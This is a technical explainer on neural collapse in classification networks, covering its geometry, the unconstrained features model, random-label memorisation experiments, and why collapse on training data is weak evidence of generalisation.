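# Neural collapse and class clustering when networks memorise random labels

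## Neural collapse, memorised labels and the question they raise

Neural collapse is a pattern that appears late in the training of neural networks that sort inputs into classes. Such a network turns each input into a list of numbers just before it chooses a class. As training continues, the lists for inputs of the same class move closer together until they nearly coincide. The points they settle on, one per class, are equally far from each other. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) reported and named the pattern in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. The same geometry also forms when the labels are random and there is nothing real to learn about the classes, although much later work treats it as evidence that a network has learned something real about them.

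A classifier network is a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector from the one below. The vector h that reaches the top layer is called the input's last-layer features. The top layer has a weight vector w_k and an offset b_k for each class k. It computes the score w_k·h + b_k for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The class mean is the average of the features of all examples with the same label, and the global mean is the average of the class means.

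Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the labels of the training examples. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which for each example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the given label. This loss can keep falling long after the network has stopped making mistakes on the training examples. With two classes, a probability of 0.6 on the given label counts as a correct answer but gives a loss of 0.51, while a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of only 0.01. Papyan and colleagues define the terminal phase of training as the period that begins at the epoch (a full pass through the training data) when training error first reaches zero.

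### Four properties

In 2020, Papyan and colleagues trained three families of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, including MNIST's handwritten digits and ImageNet's thousand categories. They left out data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping and flipping training images, so every epoch used the same images. As training continued past zero error, four things happened together.

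The features of examples with the same label moved towards their class mean, and the variation within each class shrank towards zero. Researchers call this variability collapse, or NC1. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) treat it as the weakest of the four claims, and so the most likely to be true. The other three mean little unless it holds. They also point out that there was little reason to expect it, since a second network could have the same boundaries between classes, and the same accuracy, while its features stayed spread out.

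The class means fell into a symmetric arrangement (NC2). Taking the global mean as the origin, they became equally long, and the angle between any two of them became the same and as wide as it can be. The name for such an arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. With three classes it consists of three arrows of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart, for instance

(1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2), (−1/2, −√3/2).

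The dot product of any two of these is −1/2, which is the cosine of 120 degrees. *Neural Collapse*, a review by Kothapalli (2022), gives the cosine for K classes as −1/(K−1). A short calculation shows that this is the widest possible spacing. If K vectors of length 1 have the same cosine c between every pair, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K−1)c. A squared length cannot be negative, so c cannot fall below −1/(K−1). The vectors reach that bound exactly when they sum to zero, as class means always do when the global mean is the origin. The angle between collapsed class means is about 96 degrees for ten classes and barely more than 90 for a thousand, as in ImageNet.

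Meanwhile, the classifier's weight vectors aligned with the class means (NC3). Each w_k became proportional to the mean of class k minus the global mean, with the same factor for every class.

The network's decisions also came to agree with those of a nearest-class-mean classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest class mean (NC4). This last property follows from the geometry. Let h be a feature vector and m_k the mean of class k, again with the global mean as the origin. The squared distance between them is |h|² − 2 h·m_k + |m_k|². The term |h|² is the same for every class, and so is |m_k|² once the means are equally long. The nearest class mean is therefore the one with the largest h·m_k. That class also has the largest score, provided that the weights align with the means and the offsets cancel the global mean. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) track the second condition as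 a separate measure in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*. The argument holds for any h, including the features of an image not used in training. A fully collapsed network therefore gives a new image the label of the nearest class mean, but the geometry doesn't guarantee that this label is correct.

Collapse does not depend on cross-entropy. In an AIhub interview, *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), Han, Papyan and Donoho describe also finding it with mean squared error loss, on three networks and five datasets. Hui and colleagues reproduced variability collapse in most of their experiments, but VGG networks kept a noticeable spread in their training features on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two collections of small photographs. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* disagrees more strongly,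 arguing that inspection of feature layers, in both artificial networks and the part of the visual cortex that processes objects, does not support the idea that each class collapses to one point. Some of this disagreement may come from inspecting different inputs, since features can cluster tightly for training images but not for new ones.

### The variability ratio

Finite training never brings the variation all the way to zero, so researchers need a number for how close a network has come. The plainest is the variability ratio, which Hui and colleagues use:

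variability ratio = (mean squared distance of features from their class mean) / (mean squared distance of class means from the global mean).

Small values mean tight clusters. The division corrects for scale. If a network shrank all its features tenfold, the distances within classes would shrink too, but the clusters would be no tighter relative to the gaps between them.

In a simple example, class A has features at 1.1 and 0.9 on a line, and class B has features at −1.1 and −0.9. The class means are 1 and −1, and the global mean is 0. Each feature lies 0.1 from its class mean, so the numerator is 0.1² = 0.01. Each class mean lies 1 from the global mean, so the denominator is 1² = 1, and the ratio is 0.01.

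Many papers use another formula, among them those of Papyan and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues and Kothapalli:

(1/K) trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺).

Σ_W is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures the spread of features around their class means in every direction, and Σ_B does the same for the spread of class means around the global mean. The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions where it is not zero and leaves the rest at zero. The same four features lie on a line, so both matrices are single numbers, Σ_W = 0.01 and Σ_B = 1. With K = 2, the result is 0.005, half the variability ratio.

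The gap can also be larger than a factor of two. Suppose the features have a second coordinate, with class A at (1.1, 0.3) and (0.9, −0.3) and class B at (−1.1, 0.3) and (−0.9, −0.3). The class means are still 1 and −1 along the first axis and 0 along the second, but the features now also spread sideways, which raises the variability ratio to 0.10. The covariance version stays at 0.005, because the class means do not differ in the sideways direction and the pseudo-inverse discards it. Values can be compared safely only if they come from the same formula. Otherwise, a reader who found 0.10 in one paper and 0.005 in another might conclude that the second network had collapsed twenty times further, even if the features were identical.

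### Labels with nothing behind them

The doubt about what neural collapse means goes back to an experiment that predates its discovery. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, with a random one and trained standard networks on it without changing the training settings. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test images, where guessing gives 10%. With the true labels and the same settings, it reached 100% in training and 85.75% on the test images. A plain network with three hidden layers of 512 units also fit every random label. On ImageNet, which has about a million training images, Inception fit 95.20% of the random labels without retuning. Training took longer than on true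 labels, but only by a small constant factor. However, AlexNet, an older convolutional network, failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

The random-label experiment is ten years old and still puzzling. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why it is not enough, without modification, to say that training reaches only a small and simple subset of the functions a large network could in principle compute, which include almost any function. If the reachable functions were simple in the classical sense, training error and test error would have to be close together. Random labels force the test error up, so the training error would have been high too, but it was close to zero.

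Memorisation here means fitting a training label in a way that depends on having seen that example and does not carry over to others. Reusable structure means features that support correct decisions on new inputs or new tasks. A label assigned without regard to the image can only be memorised, since no other image holds any clue to it. A network trained on real photographs may both learn features that identify frogs in new images and memorise a few blurred or mislabelled pictures that fit no general rule. Training accuracy does not distinguish memorisation from learning reusable structure, since it was 100% in both Inception runs.

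### What the discoverers claimed for collapse

Could the geometry of the features show whether a network will generalise, which training accuracy cannot? Papyan and colleagues wrote that the geometry "confers important benefits, including better generalization performance, better robustness, and better interpretability". Generalisation here means accuracy on inputs outside the training set. Large networks often do well on new data after fitting every training example, and Papyan and colleagues explicitly hypothesised that the benefits of training them that far might be directly related to collapse.

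Neural collapse is appealing partly because it separates the classes well. In the three-class simplex with means of length 1, any two means are √3, or about 1.73, apart, so a feature on its class mean has to move about 0.87 before the decision changes. No other arrangement of three means of that length gives all of them so much room. The decision rule is also easy to interpret, at least in its last step, because it only compares a few distances. However, classifying a new image correctly depends on all the layers below placing its features near the right mean.

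For evidence on generalisation, Papyan and colleagues compared each network's test accuracy at the epoch where training error reached zero with its test accuracy at the last epoch. Most networks had improved a little by the end, and some had got worse. The team also found that adversarial robustness, which is resistance to small image changes designed to flip the network's answer, improved over the terminal phase. The results suggest that training past zero error usually did not harm test accuracy and often improved it slightly, despite the old worry that it leads to overfitting. They do not show whether collapse caused the improvements, because every layer keeps changing as the loss falls and collapse is only one of the differences between the earlier and later networks.

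In the interview with AIhub, the discoverers of neural collapse named its implications for generalisation as a topic for future work, and said that they had seen collapse on test data too, "but at a much slower rate". By then Zhu and colleagues had trained the same ResNet architecture with three different optimisation algorithms. All the networks collapsed, but their test accuracies differed notably. Zhu and colleagues had also seen collapse in networks that fit a version of CIFAR-10 with every label randomised. They concluded that collapse "cannot fully explain network generalization".

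Suppose a network's features form tight clusters at the corners of a simplex. The network may have been trained on true labels or random ones. If collapse occurs in both cases, what does observing it show?

Part of the difficulty, as Hui and colleagues observe, is that the literature often leaves unclear whether "neural collapse" refers to the examples a network trained on or to new ones. These are different measurements and need separate names, such as training-set collapse for the training examples and held-out collapse for new ones. The clusters that form under random labels are a case of training-set collapse.

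## Why the training loss collapses features whatever the labels are

The training loss alone can explain why features collapse under random labels, at least in a simplified problem that leaves out the images. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020) introduced this problem, called the unconstrained features model, soon after neural collapse was discovered. The model keeps only the network's last layer and lets training move each example's feature vector anywhere, as if the lower layers could send any image to any point. Zhu and colleagues justify this simplification by arguing that large networks can approximate almost any function.

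Let the training set contain N examples in K classes. Example i has the label y_i and a feature vector h_i with d entries. The weight vectors w_k form the rows of a matrix W, the features form the columns of a matrix H, and the offsets form a vector b. Zhu and colleagues minimise

f(W, H, b) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(W h_i + b, y_i) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖².

The sum runs over all examples, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W, and the positive constants λ set the strength of each penalty. Without the penalties on W and H, the objective would have no minimum, because once a network makes no mistakes, scaling up its scores always lowers the cross-entropy.

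Real training penalises the weights of every layer, not the features. Zhu and colleagues argue that this makes little difference, since bounded inputs and small weights also keep the features short. They trained a ResNet18 with each penalty, and the features collapsed to a similar degree. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.92% with the penalty on features and 78.42% with the usual one.

### Averaging the features of a class

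Features in the same class must coincide at any global minimum. If the features of some class were spread out, we could move them all to their class mean m while keeping W and b fixed.

Replacing the features in a class with their average cannot increase the cross-entropy part of f. All the examples in the class share one label y, and for a fixed y, ℓ(Wh + b, y) is a convex function of h, so its value at the average of the features is at most the average of its values at those features.

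The penalty on H falls, because

average of |h_i|² = |m|² + average of |h_i − m|².

The move removes the last term, which is positive unless the features were already equal. A point where features within a class differ is therefore not a global minimum, because the move would lower the loss.

For example, suppose there are two classes and a single feature h, and the loss for class A is log(1 + e^(−h)). Two examples of class A at h = 1 and h = 3 have losses of 0.313 and 0.049, which average 0.181. If both move to h = 2, each has a loss of 0.127, and the average squared length drops from 5 to 4.

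Zhu and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a longer argument, which uses lower bounds on the loss and also gives the arrangement of the class means. The averaging argument gives only variability collapse, but it makes few assumptions. The classes can differ in size, the number of features doesn't matter, and W doesn't have to be well chosen. Consistent with this last point, when Zhu and colleagues froze the last layer as a simplex ETF from the start and trained only the layers below, variation within classes shrank as much as in ordinary training, and test accuracy was about the same.

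The argument depends on H being penalised. Mixon and colleagues studied squared error without penalties, where many global minima have spread-out features, because differences between features in directions that W maps to zero don't change the loss. Gradient descent still tended towards collapse. In a simulation with three classes, three examples per class and 15 feature dimensions, training ended closer to full collapse when it started closer to zero.

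### Shuffling the labels

The objective f contains the labels and the features but not the inputs. This fact is central to explaining collapse under random labels.

Suppose example 1 is a photograph of a frog and example 2 is a photograph of a truck, and we swap their labels. If we also swap h_1 and h_2, every term of f keeps its value. The same is true for any reshuffling of the labels, as long as we rearrange the columns of H in the same way. So the minimum has the same value as before, with the same W and b, and its clusters are exactly as tight. The only difference is that the frog's feature vector is now at the point for trucks. In this model, the geometry of the clusters doesn't depend on whether the labels match the images.

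Shuffling the labels keeps the number of examples in each class the same, but drawing each label at random makes the classes slightly unequal. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 10 classes, so with randomly drawn labels the expected size of a class is 5,000 and the standard deviation is √(50,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 67. The largest class will typically be about 4% bigger than the smallest. Variability collapse holds for classes of any size, so this imbalance does not affect it. The class means may not form an exact simplex, since the proof of that part assumes equal classes, but the imbalance is so small that the assumption nearly holds.

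### Why training can find the collapsed solution

A global minimum matters little if training gets stuck elsewhere, so Zhu and colleagues also studied the critical points of f, where the slope is zero in every direction and gradient descent could in principle stop.

The theorem assumes positive penalties on W and H and the same number n of examples in each class. If d is at least K, every global minimiser has the collapsed form, in which every feature of class k equals √(λ_W/(λ_H n)) w_k and the weight vectors form a simplex ETF. If d is larger than K, every critical point that is not a global minimiser is a strict saddle, meaning the loss curves downwards in at least one direction.

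A small example shows what a strict saddle looks like. Let w and h be single numbers, and consider

log(1 + e^(−wh)) + 0.05(w² + h²).

Both slopes are zero at w = h = 0, where the value is 0.693. The value falls to 0.601 if w and h both rise to 0.5, but it increases to 0.851 if w rises to 0.5 and h falls to −0.5. Gradient descent that starts exactly at the origin stays there, but from almost any other starting point it ends up elsewhere.

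In the full problem, too, gradient descent from a random start almost surely escapes the strict saddles. There are no poor local minima, so it ends at a collapsed solution. This helps to explain why Zhu and colleagues saw collapse with three different optimisation algorithms.

Ordinary image classifiers easily meet the condition d > K. A ResNet typically has 512 last-layer features for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, and 2,048 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The proof needs this condition so that W maps at least one feature direction to zero. It uses that direction to show that the loss can be lowered from each saddle point. The condition fails for recommendation systems that choose among more items than they have features.

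The penalties must also not be too strong. If the product λ_W λ_H is 1/(K²n) or more, f is smallest at W = H = 0, where every feature is at the origin and there are no clusters. For ten classes of 5,000 examples, that limit is 2 × 10⁻⁶. In their comparison of penalties, Zhu and colleagues used λ_W = 0.01 and λ_H = 0.00001, whose product is a twentieth of that limit. With these values, the minimum of f gives each training example a probability of about 0.80 on its label, whether the labels are true or shuffled.

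If a network trains without any penalty, W and H grow forever and only their direction can settle. Earlier work by Ji and colleagues narrowed down the possible directions without ruling out saddles. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, prove that training by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, reaches the collapsed geometry. Their proof requires the number of classes to be a power of two and a special choice of starting weights. With eight or more classes, some starting points make standard measures of distance from collapse rise before they fall, and training can stay near an uncollapsed saddle for an arbitrarily long time. So even in this simple model, an uncollapsed network may just need more training.

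### What free features leave out

In the model, random labels are no harder to fit than true ones, because shuffling the labels only reorders the columns of H. But Zhang and colleagues found that real networks took longer to train on random labels, and that AlexNet failed to converge on them with weight decay. The inputs therefore affect how a network reaches its features, even if they have little influence on the final geometry.

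One limit is duplicate images. If a dataset contains the same photograph twice, random labelling may call one copy a frog and the other a truck. Free features can place the copies at different points, but a network computes its features from the image, so it must place both at the same point. Nearly identical photographs are less of an obstacle, but the network's output must change sharply between them if their labels differ.

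The model also defines no features for images outside the training set. Mixon and colleagues write that it "has no hope of generalizing to a test set". Zhu and colleagues note that infinitely many networks can produce the same collapsed H on the training examples and still differ on new ones. Results about new examples therefore have to include the network in the analysis. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) does this to bound the gap in within-class variance between the training data and the wider population.

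### When a shallow network can collapse

Hong and Ling (2024), in *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, ask when a network that computes its features from data will have a collapsed global minimum. They study networks with two or three layers and ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z, so all features are non-negative. For this case, they derive a threshold on weight decay above which the best solution is again zero. They keep the penalty on the features. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, point out that this differs from weight decay in practice. Penalising the features does make the question simpler, because if the network can produce the best collapsed features, no other features it can produce will have a lower loss.

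For two-layer networks, Hong and Ling's condition depends on the dimension of the data, the number of examples and the signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how far apart the classes are compared with the spread within each class. Counting equations shows why the condition doesn't depend on the network's width, even though wider networks can usually fit more.

In a two-layer network, each feature has the form max(0, u·x), where x is the input and u is the weight vector of one hidden unit. If a class collapses to a point where this feature has a positive value c, then u·x = c for all n inputs in the class. This gives n equations whose unknowns are the entries of u, and they normally have no solution when n is larger than the number of entries. Adding hidden units doesn't help, because each new unit has its own u that must satisfy the same equations.

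A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and each class has 5,000 training images. Barring coincidences, no two-layer network of this kind can therefore collapse those images exactly, however wide it is, with true labels or random ones. With 1,000 images per class there would be enough unknowns, but the unit must also give a constant value on every other class. The easiest value is zero, which only requires u·x ≤ 0. This is easier to satisfy when the classes lie far apart, which is why the signal-to-noise ratio matters.

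A third layer removes most of these restrictions. Hong and Ling show that three-layer networks have collapsed global minima whenever the first layer is wide enough. This is plausible because, if the first layer turns N training inputs into N linearly independent vectors, the next layer can map them to any N non-negative targets. The network then has nearly as much freedom on its training set as the unconstrained features model, so the shuffling argument applies again.

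Their results on generalisation support this. When the signal-to-noise ratio is too low, a network can collapse and still generalise badly. Random labels are the extreme case, because all the classes come from one distribution and there is no signal. A flexible enough network can still gather the training examples into clusters, but a new image's position among those clusters won't predict its label.

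### Deeper networks and gradient training

Later theory extends collapse results to more realistic architectures. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that the global optima of these networks are approximately collapsed, for both cross-entropy and squared error, and get closer to exact collapse as depth grows. Its experiments on image and language data show the same trend. The symmetric arrangement of the class means seems more fragile. Wu and Mondelli describe an earlier result for free features followed by several trainable layers, with more than two classes. The global optima in that setting keep variability collapse, but the means no longer form a simplex because the penalties favour lower-rank solutions.

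A theorem about global optima doesn't show that training finds them. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) analyses training itself, but assumes orthogonally separable data, which requires inputs with the same label to point in broadly similar directions and inputs with different labels not to. Random labels usually break this assumption because they give similar photographs different labels.

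Wu and Mondelli obtain a result that does not depend on how the labels relate to the inputs. Their network has three layers. The first is so wide that they describe its units by a probability distribution (the mean-field limit). The second produces a vector h(x) of p features, and the last computes the output γWᵀh(x), where γ is a constant and W now has one column per class. They train the network on squared error with weight decay, adding a little random noise.

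They prove that features nearly collapse at any point where the training loss is small and the slope with respect to the lower layers' weights is close to zero. The reason is similar to the averaging argument. Any part of h(x) in a direction that the last layer ignores adds to the penalty without improving the fit, so it must be close to zero. The remaining part has to produce the right output. If y is the vector with a 1 for the given class and 0 elsewhere, then γWᵀh(x) ≈ y, which leaves

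h(x) ≈ (1/γ) W(WᵀW)⁻¹ y.

The right-hand side contains the label but not the input, so all examples with the same label get nearly the same features. Wu and Mondelli bound the error in terms of the remaining loss and slope.

They also prove that gradient flow reaches such points if the penalties are weak and γ is large enough. The inputs must be bounded, and there must be at least one coordinate in which they are all different and nonzero. The classes must be the same size, but the labels need not be related to the inputs. The theorem therefore covers shuffled labels as well as true ones, this time for a network that computes its features from data.

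In one experiment, Wu and Mondelli grouped the MNIST digits by their remainder on division by three, so that 0, 3, 6 and 9 formed a single class. They trained on 10,000 images from each of the three classes, with 16 features. Variation within the classes fell along with the loss, even though a 0 and a 9 look no more alike than digits from different classes. This shows that a class can collapse without being visually coherent, but it was not a test with random labels, because the labels were still predictable from the images.

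Wu and Mondelli's result on test error needs a further assumption about the data. For each class k, there must be a direction u_k in which every possible input from that class scores at least some positive margin τ, and every input from another class scores below −τ. They also train in two stages, first finding the best lower layers for a fixed last layer and then training all the layers together. Under these conditions, the training features collapse to any chosen degree, and the test error tends to zero as the number of examples n grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

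The guarantee describes a trend and is too loose to predict accuracy at realistic sizes. One of the two terms in the bound is 6K√(log(2/δ)/n), where δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. With ten classes, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that term alone is about 0.52, so the theorem cannot guarantee even 50% accuracy.

Random labels violate the separation assumption. Any image can receive any label, so no direction can give every possible member of one class a positive score and every possible member of another a negative one. Wu and Mondelli need the assumption to prove low test error but not to prove collapse, so their proof of collapse still applies to random labels.

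## Random-label experiments and what they rule out

If the theory is right, a network flexible enough to fit random labels should also show neural collapse on them. Zhu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by replacing every training label with a random one. They trained a four-layer perceptron, which treats an image as a list of numbers, and a ResNet18, each at several widths (the number of units or channels in a layer). They trained the perceptron with a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.0001, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the slope of the loss on small batches of examples.

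Sufficiently wide networks fit all the random labels, and their features collapsed. Narrower networks made more training errors, and their features collapsed less. Zhu and colleagues concluded that networks memorise "in a particular way", by moving the classes as far apart as possible and separating them with the widest possible margin. They ran the experiment to justify treating features as free variables, but it also shows that ordinary training can produce collapse even when there is nothing to generalise.

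Width matters so much here because random labels can't be compressed. Each of the 50,000 labels carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so a network that fits them all must store about 166,000 bits about them in its weights. With true labels, a single rule can classify thousands of images correctly.

Part of the link between training error and collapse is arithmetic, because a network with many errors cannot have tight clusters. Suppose the ten class means form a simplex with vectors of length 1, and the network picks the nearest class mean. The squared distance between two means is then 2 + 2/9 = 20/9. A misclassified example is closer to another mean than to its own, so its squared distance from its own mean is at least a quarter of that, or 5/9. If a network misclassifies 20% of its training examples, its variability ratio must be at least 0.2 × 5/9, or about 0.11. Zero errors do not force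 the clusters to be tight, so the collapse of the wide networks is a real finding about training.

Mixon and colleagues report no random-label experiment in their 2020 paper. Their simulations have no images, so no label can be right or wrong for its input.

### Comparing true and random labels

Even if true and random labels both lead to collapse, random labels might lead to it more slowly or leave looser clusters. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) provides indirect evidence by comparing the margins of training examples in two convolutional networks, one trained on true labels and the other on random ones. An example's margin is the gap between the score for its own label and the highest score for any other. In a fully collapsed network, all examples of a class have the same features and so the same margin.

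The margins were larger with true labels than with random labels. When the researchers divided the range of margins into ten bins, the lowest bin held one example for true labels and 14 for random labels. The margins were also far from equal after 200 epochs, so collapse was incomplete. Zhang and colleagues found that networks take longer to fit random labels, so the margins may have been smaller with random labels because that network was at an earlier stage of the same process.

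True and random labels also affect a network's inner layers differently. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports training a perceptron, a VGG network and an LSTM (a network for sequences) on both kinds of label and comparing the rank of their weight matrices, which is roughly the number of independent directions a layer uses. The inner layers had low rank with true labels and much higher rank with random ones. The paper suggests that this is because a few directions can capture the structure shared by images of a real class, whereas random labels require the network to treat examples separately. The LSTM gave similar results, although it never fit its random labels perfectly. Rank does not measure collapse, but the result suggests that networks can differ a lot internally even when both fit their training labels.

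### Building a collapsed network with any test accuracy

Collapse on the training set is not sufficient for generalisation. A simple counterexample is a lookup table that maps images to the K corners of a simplex in feature space, which are also the classifier's weight vectors. It sends every training image to the corner for its label and every other image to an arbitrary corner, chosen for example by the sum of its pixel values modulo K. The training features are perfectly collapsed, with a variability ratio of exactly zero, but test accuracy is about 1/K if the arbitrary corners are unrelated to what the images show. The features of new images are also tightly clustered, mostly at the wrong corners.

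A neural network can do the same. Let g be the feature map of any network that uses this classifier, x_i the training images, y_i their labels and v_k the corner for class k. For each training image, define

b_i(x) = max(0, 1 − Σ_j |x_j − x_ij|),

where the sum runs over all the numbers in the image. If pixel values are whole numbers, two different images have a total difference of at least 1. So b_i equals 1 on training image i and 0 on every other image. Now define the new features as

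h(x) = g(x) + Σ_i b_i(x) (v_{y_i} − g(x_i)).

The correction replaces g(x_i) with the correct corner on each training image x_i. Every b_i is zero on all other images, so h(x) = g(x) there. ReLU units can compute this because |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). The construction works as long as no image appears twice with different labels.

This correction can make any network g collapse perfectly on its training set without changing its answer for any new image. The corrected network h has the same test accuracy as g, whether g classifies 95% of new images correctly or only guesses. This holds even if the labels y_i are random. The features of the training images alone therefore place no upper or lower limit on test accuracy.

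Nobody would build such a network. For CIFAR-10, it would need two units for each of the 3,072 numbers in each of 50,000 images, or about 307 million units just to compare images. In the random-label experiments, however, ordinary training produced collapsed networks that had only memorised their labels. This counters the objection that ordinary training never finds solutions like this, and that only good networks therefore collapse in practice.

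### How much collapse should change our beliefs

Evidence can be useful without being conclusive, so a better question is how far collapse should move our beliefs. Suppose we don't know whether a network has learned to classify new images or has only memorised its training labels. By Bayes' rule, observing collapse multiplies the odds of learning against memorising by

P(collapse | learning) / P(collapse | memorising).

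Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of networks that learn end up collapsed, and 95% of networks that memorise do. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. If we start at even odds, observing collapse raises the probability that the network has learned from 50% to 51%. Collapse is weak evidence of learning here because it's almost as common among networks that memorise as among those that learn.

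Testing the network on new images gives much stronger evidence of whether it has learned or memorised. Suppose a network that has learned gets 85% of new images right and one that has memorised gets 10%. If the tested network classifies eight out of ten new images correctly, the odds that it has learned rather than memorised increase by a factor of (0.85/0.1)⁸ × (0.15/0.9)², which is more than 700,000.

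With the same invented numbers, a lack of collapse would be more informative than collapse. Only 1% of learning networks and 5% of memorising ones fail to collapse, so the odds that a network is learning fall by a factor of five, and the probability drops from 50% to 17%. However, this assumes we know how often each kind of network collapses under the training method used, and the true rates may be very different from 99% and 95%.

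The ratio can also be larger if we measure at the right time. Suppose that after some number of epochs 90% of learning networks have collapsed, but only 30% of memorising ones have, because random labels take longer to fit. Collapse would then triple the odds that the network is learning. To use this, we would need to know how fast the same architecture collapses on random labels, and we might already get most of the same information from the training accuracy. The tightness of the clusters might help too. *Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie and colleagues, 2022) reports that memorising noisy labels loosens them.

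If a network is too narrow to memorise 50,000 random labels but reaches zero training error on the true ones, it must have found some regularity in the true labels. The evidence for this is that such a small network fits so many labels, and that evidence would be just as strong if the network's features had not collapsed.

### Collapsed networks trained on true labels

Random labels are an extreme case, and someone who uses a classifier usually knows that most of its labels are right. Even with true labels, however, collapse does not seem to distinguish better networks from worse ones. Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on the true labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with three algorithms: SGD; Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately; and L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss from recent steps. Every network collapsed, but their test accuracies differed.

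Zhu and colleagues trained each network for 200 epochs with weight decay of 0.0005 and no data augmentation. The architecture, data and labels were the same, so the difference in accuracy must come from how training shaped the network, and the collapse measures did not reflect it. This shows that two collapsed networks can differ in accuracy, but a comparison of only three algorithms is too small to rule out a correlation between collapse and accuracy across many networks. Zhu and colleagues also note that other versions of L-BFGS might generalise differently.

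Zhu and colleagues also described collapse as independent of the training algorithm, but later work qualifies this claim. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3,900 training runs on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Networks trained with Adam often showed neural collapse, but those trained with AdamW did not. The two algorithms differ mainly in how they apply weight decay. Adam adds the decay term to the slope of the loss before rescaling the sum for each weight, while AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step.

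For a ResNet9 on FashionMNIST, Zhao and colleagues' measure of variation within classes ended at 0.05 with SGD, 0.04 with Adam and 0.20 with AdamW. Even with AdamW it fell by 97%, so the clusters did tighten, but the symmetric arrangement was further from complete. In a fully collapsed network, the weight vectors w_k add up to zero because they are proportional to class means measured from the global mean. The size of this sum ended near 0.0002 with SGD and at 5.33 with AdamW.

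SGD with weight decay brings the sum of the class weight vectors w_k to zero. For one example with features h, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to w_k is (p_k − y_k)h, where p_k is the probability that the network assigns to class k, and y_k is 1 for the given label and 0 otherwise. Both the p_k and the y_k add up to 1 over the classes, so the slopes add up to zero. SGD steps on the loss therefore leave the sum of the weight vectors unchanged, while weight decay steadily shrinks it. This also holds for random labels, because the y_k add up to 1 whichever label is given. AdamW rescales each slope separately, so the slopes no longer cancel.

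In another comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained two networks with the same weight decay but different momentum, which controls how much each training step carries over from earlier ones. The networks reached almost the same training loss, but their collapse measures differed considerably. Whether collapse appears therefore depends on details of the training method as well as on what a network has learned, so it is risky to treat a lack of collapse as a sign of memorisation, especially in a network trained with AdamW.

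### Margins and test accuracy

In *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) use margins to try to explain why test accuracy can improve after training error reaches zero and why collapsed networks can still differ. Let p_min be the smallest margin of any training example, and let L be the cross-entropy summed over the training set. They show that log(1 + e^(−p_min)) ≤ L, so the smallest margin must grow as the loss falls. A total loss of 0.01 guarantees a margin of at least 4.6, and 0.0001 guarantees at least 9.2.

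They then bound the test error. For K classes with n training examples each, and with every training example classified correctly by the required margin, their bound is roughly

test error ≲ (1/K) Σ_y Σ_{y'≠y} [ R/γ_{yy'} + √(log(log₂(4B/γ_{yy'}))/n) ].

Here γ_{yy'} is the margin between classes y and y', and B is the largest score gap that the allowed networks can produce. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well those networks can match random signs. To calculate it, we give each of n images a random +1 or −1, find the allowed network whose score gaps agree best with these signs, and average the agreement over many draws. The bound shrinks as the margins grow, and Gao and colleagues offer this as the reason further training improves test accuracy.

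R essentially measures how well the allowed networks can fit random labels, so the bound is weak for networks that can memorise. If the allowed networks can fit random labels with a margin of γ_r, they can match random signs with a score gap of at least γ_r on every image, so R is at least γ_r. With ten classes and equal margins γ, the first part of the bound is 9R/γ, which is at least 9γ_r/γ. For a network trained on random labels, γ = γ_r, so the bound on the error is at least 900%. This is correct but uninformative, as any correct bound must be when the true error is about 90%. With true labels, the first part falls below 90% only if the margins are more than ten times as large as those for random labels.

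If the bound separates learning from memorising, it does so through the size of the margins. Two networks can be equally collapsed and have very different margins. *Distribution of Classification Margins* reports larger margins for true labels, which is consistent with this, but margins must be put on a common scale before they can be compared, because doubling every score doubles the margins without changing any decision. A drop in the upper bound from, say, 900% to 700% also does not show that the error itself has fallen.

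### Why equally collapsed networks differ

To test whether the particular simplex matters, Gao and colleagues froze the classifier before training. They created ten versions by reassigning the classes to different corners and ten by rotating the whole simplex. They trained ResNet32, VGG11 and DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with each version, using the same random seed. All the networks reached 100% training accuracy and nearly zero loss, which the team took as the sign of collapse, but their test accuracies differed significantly.

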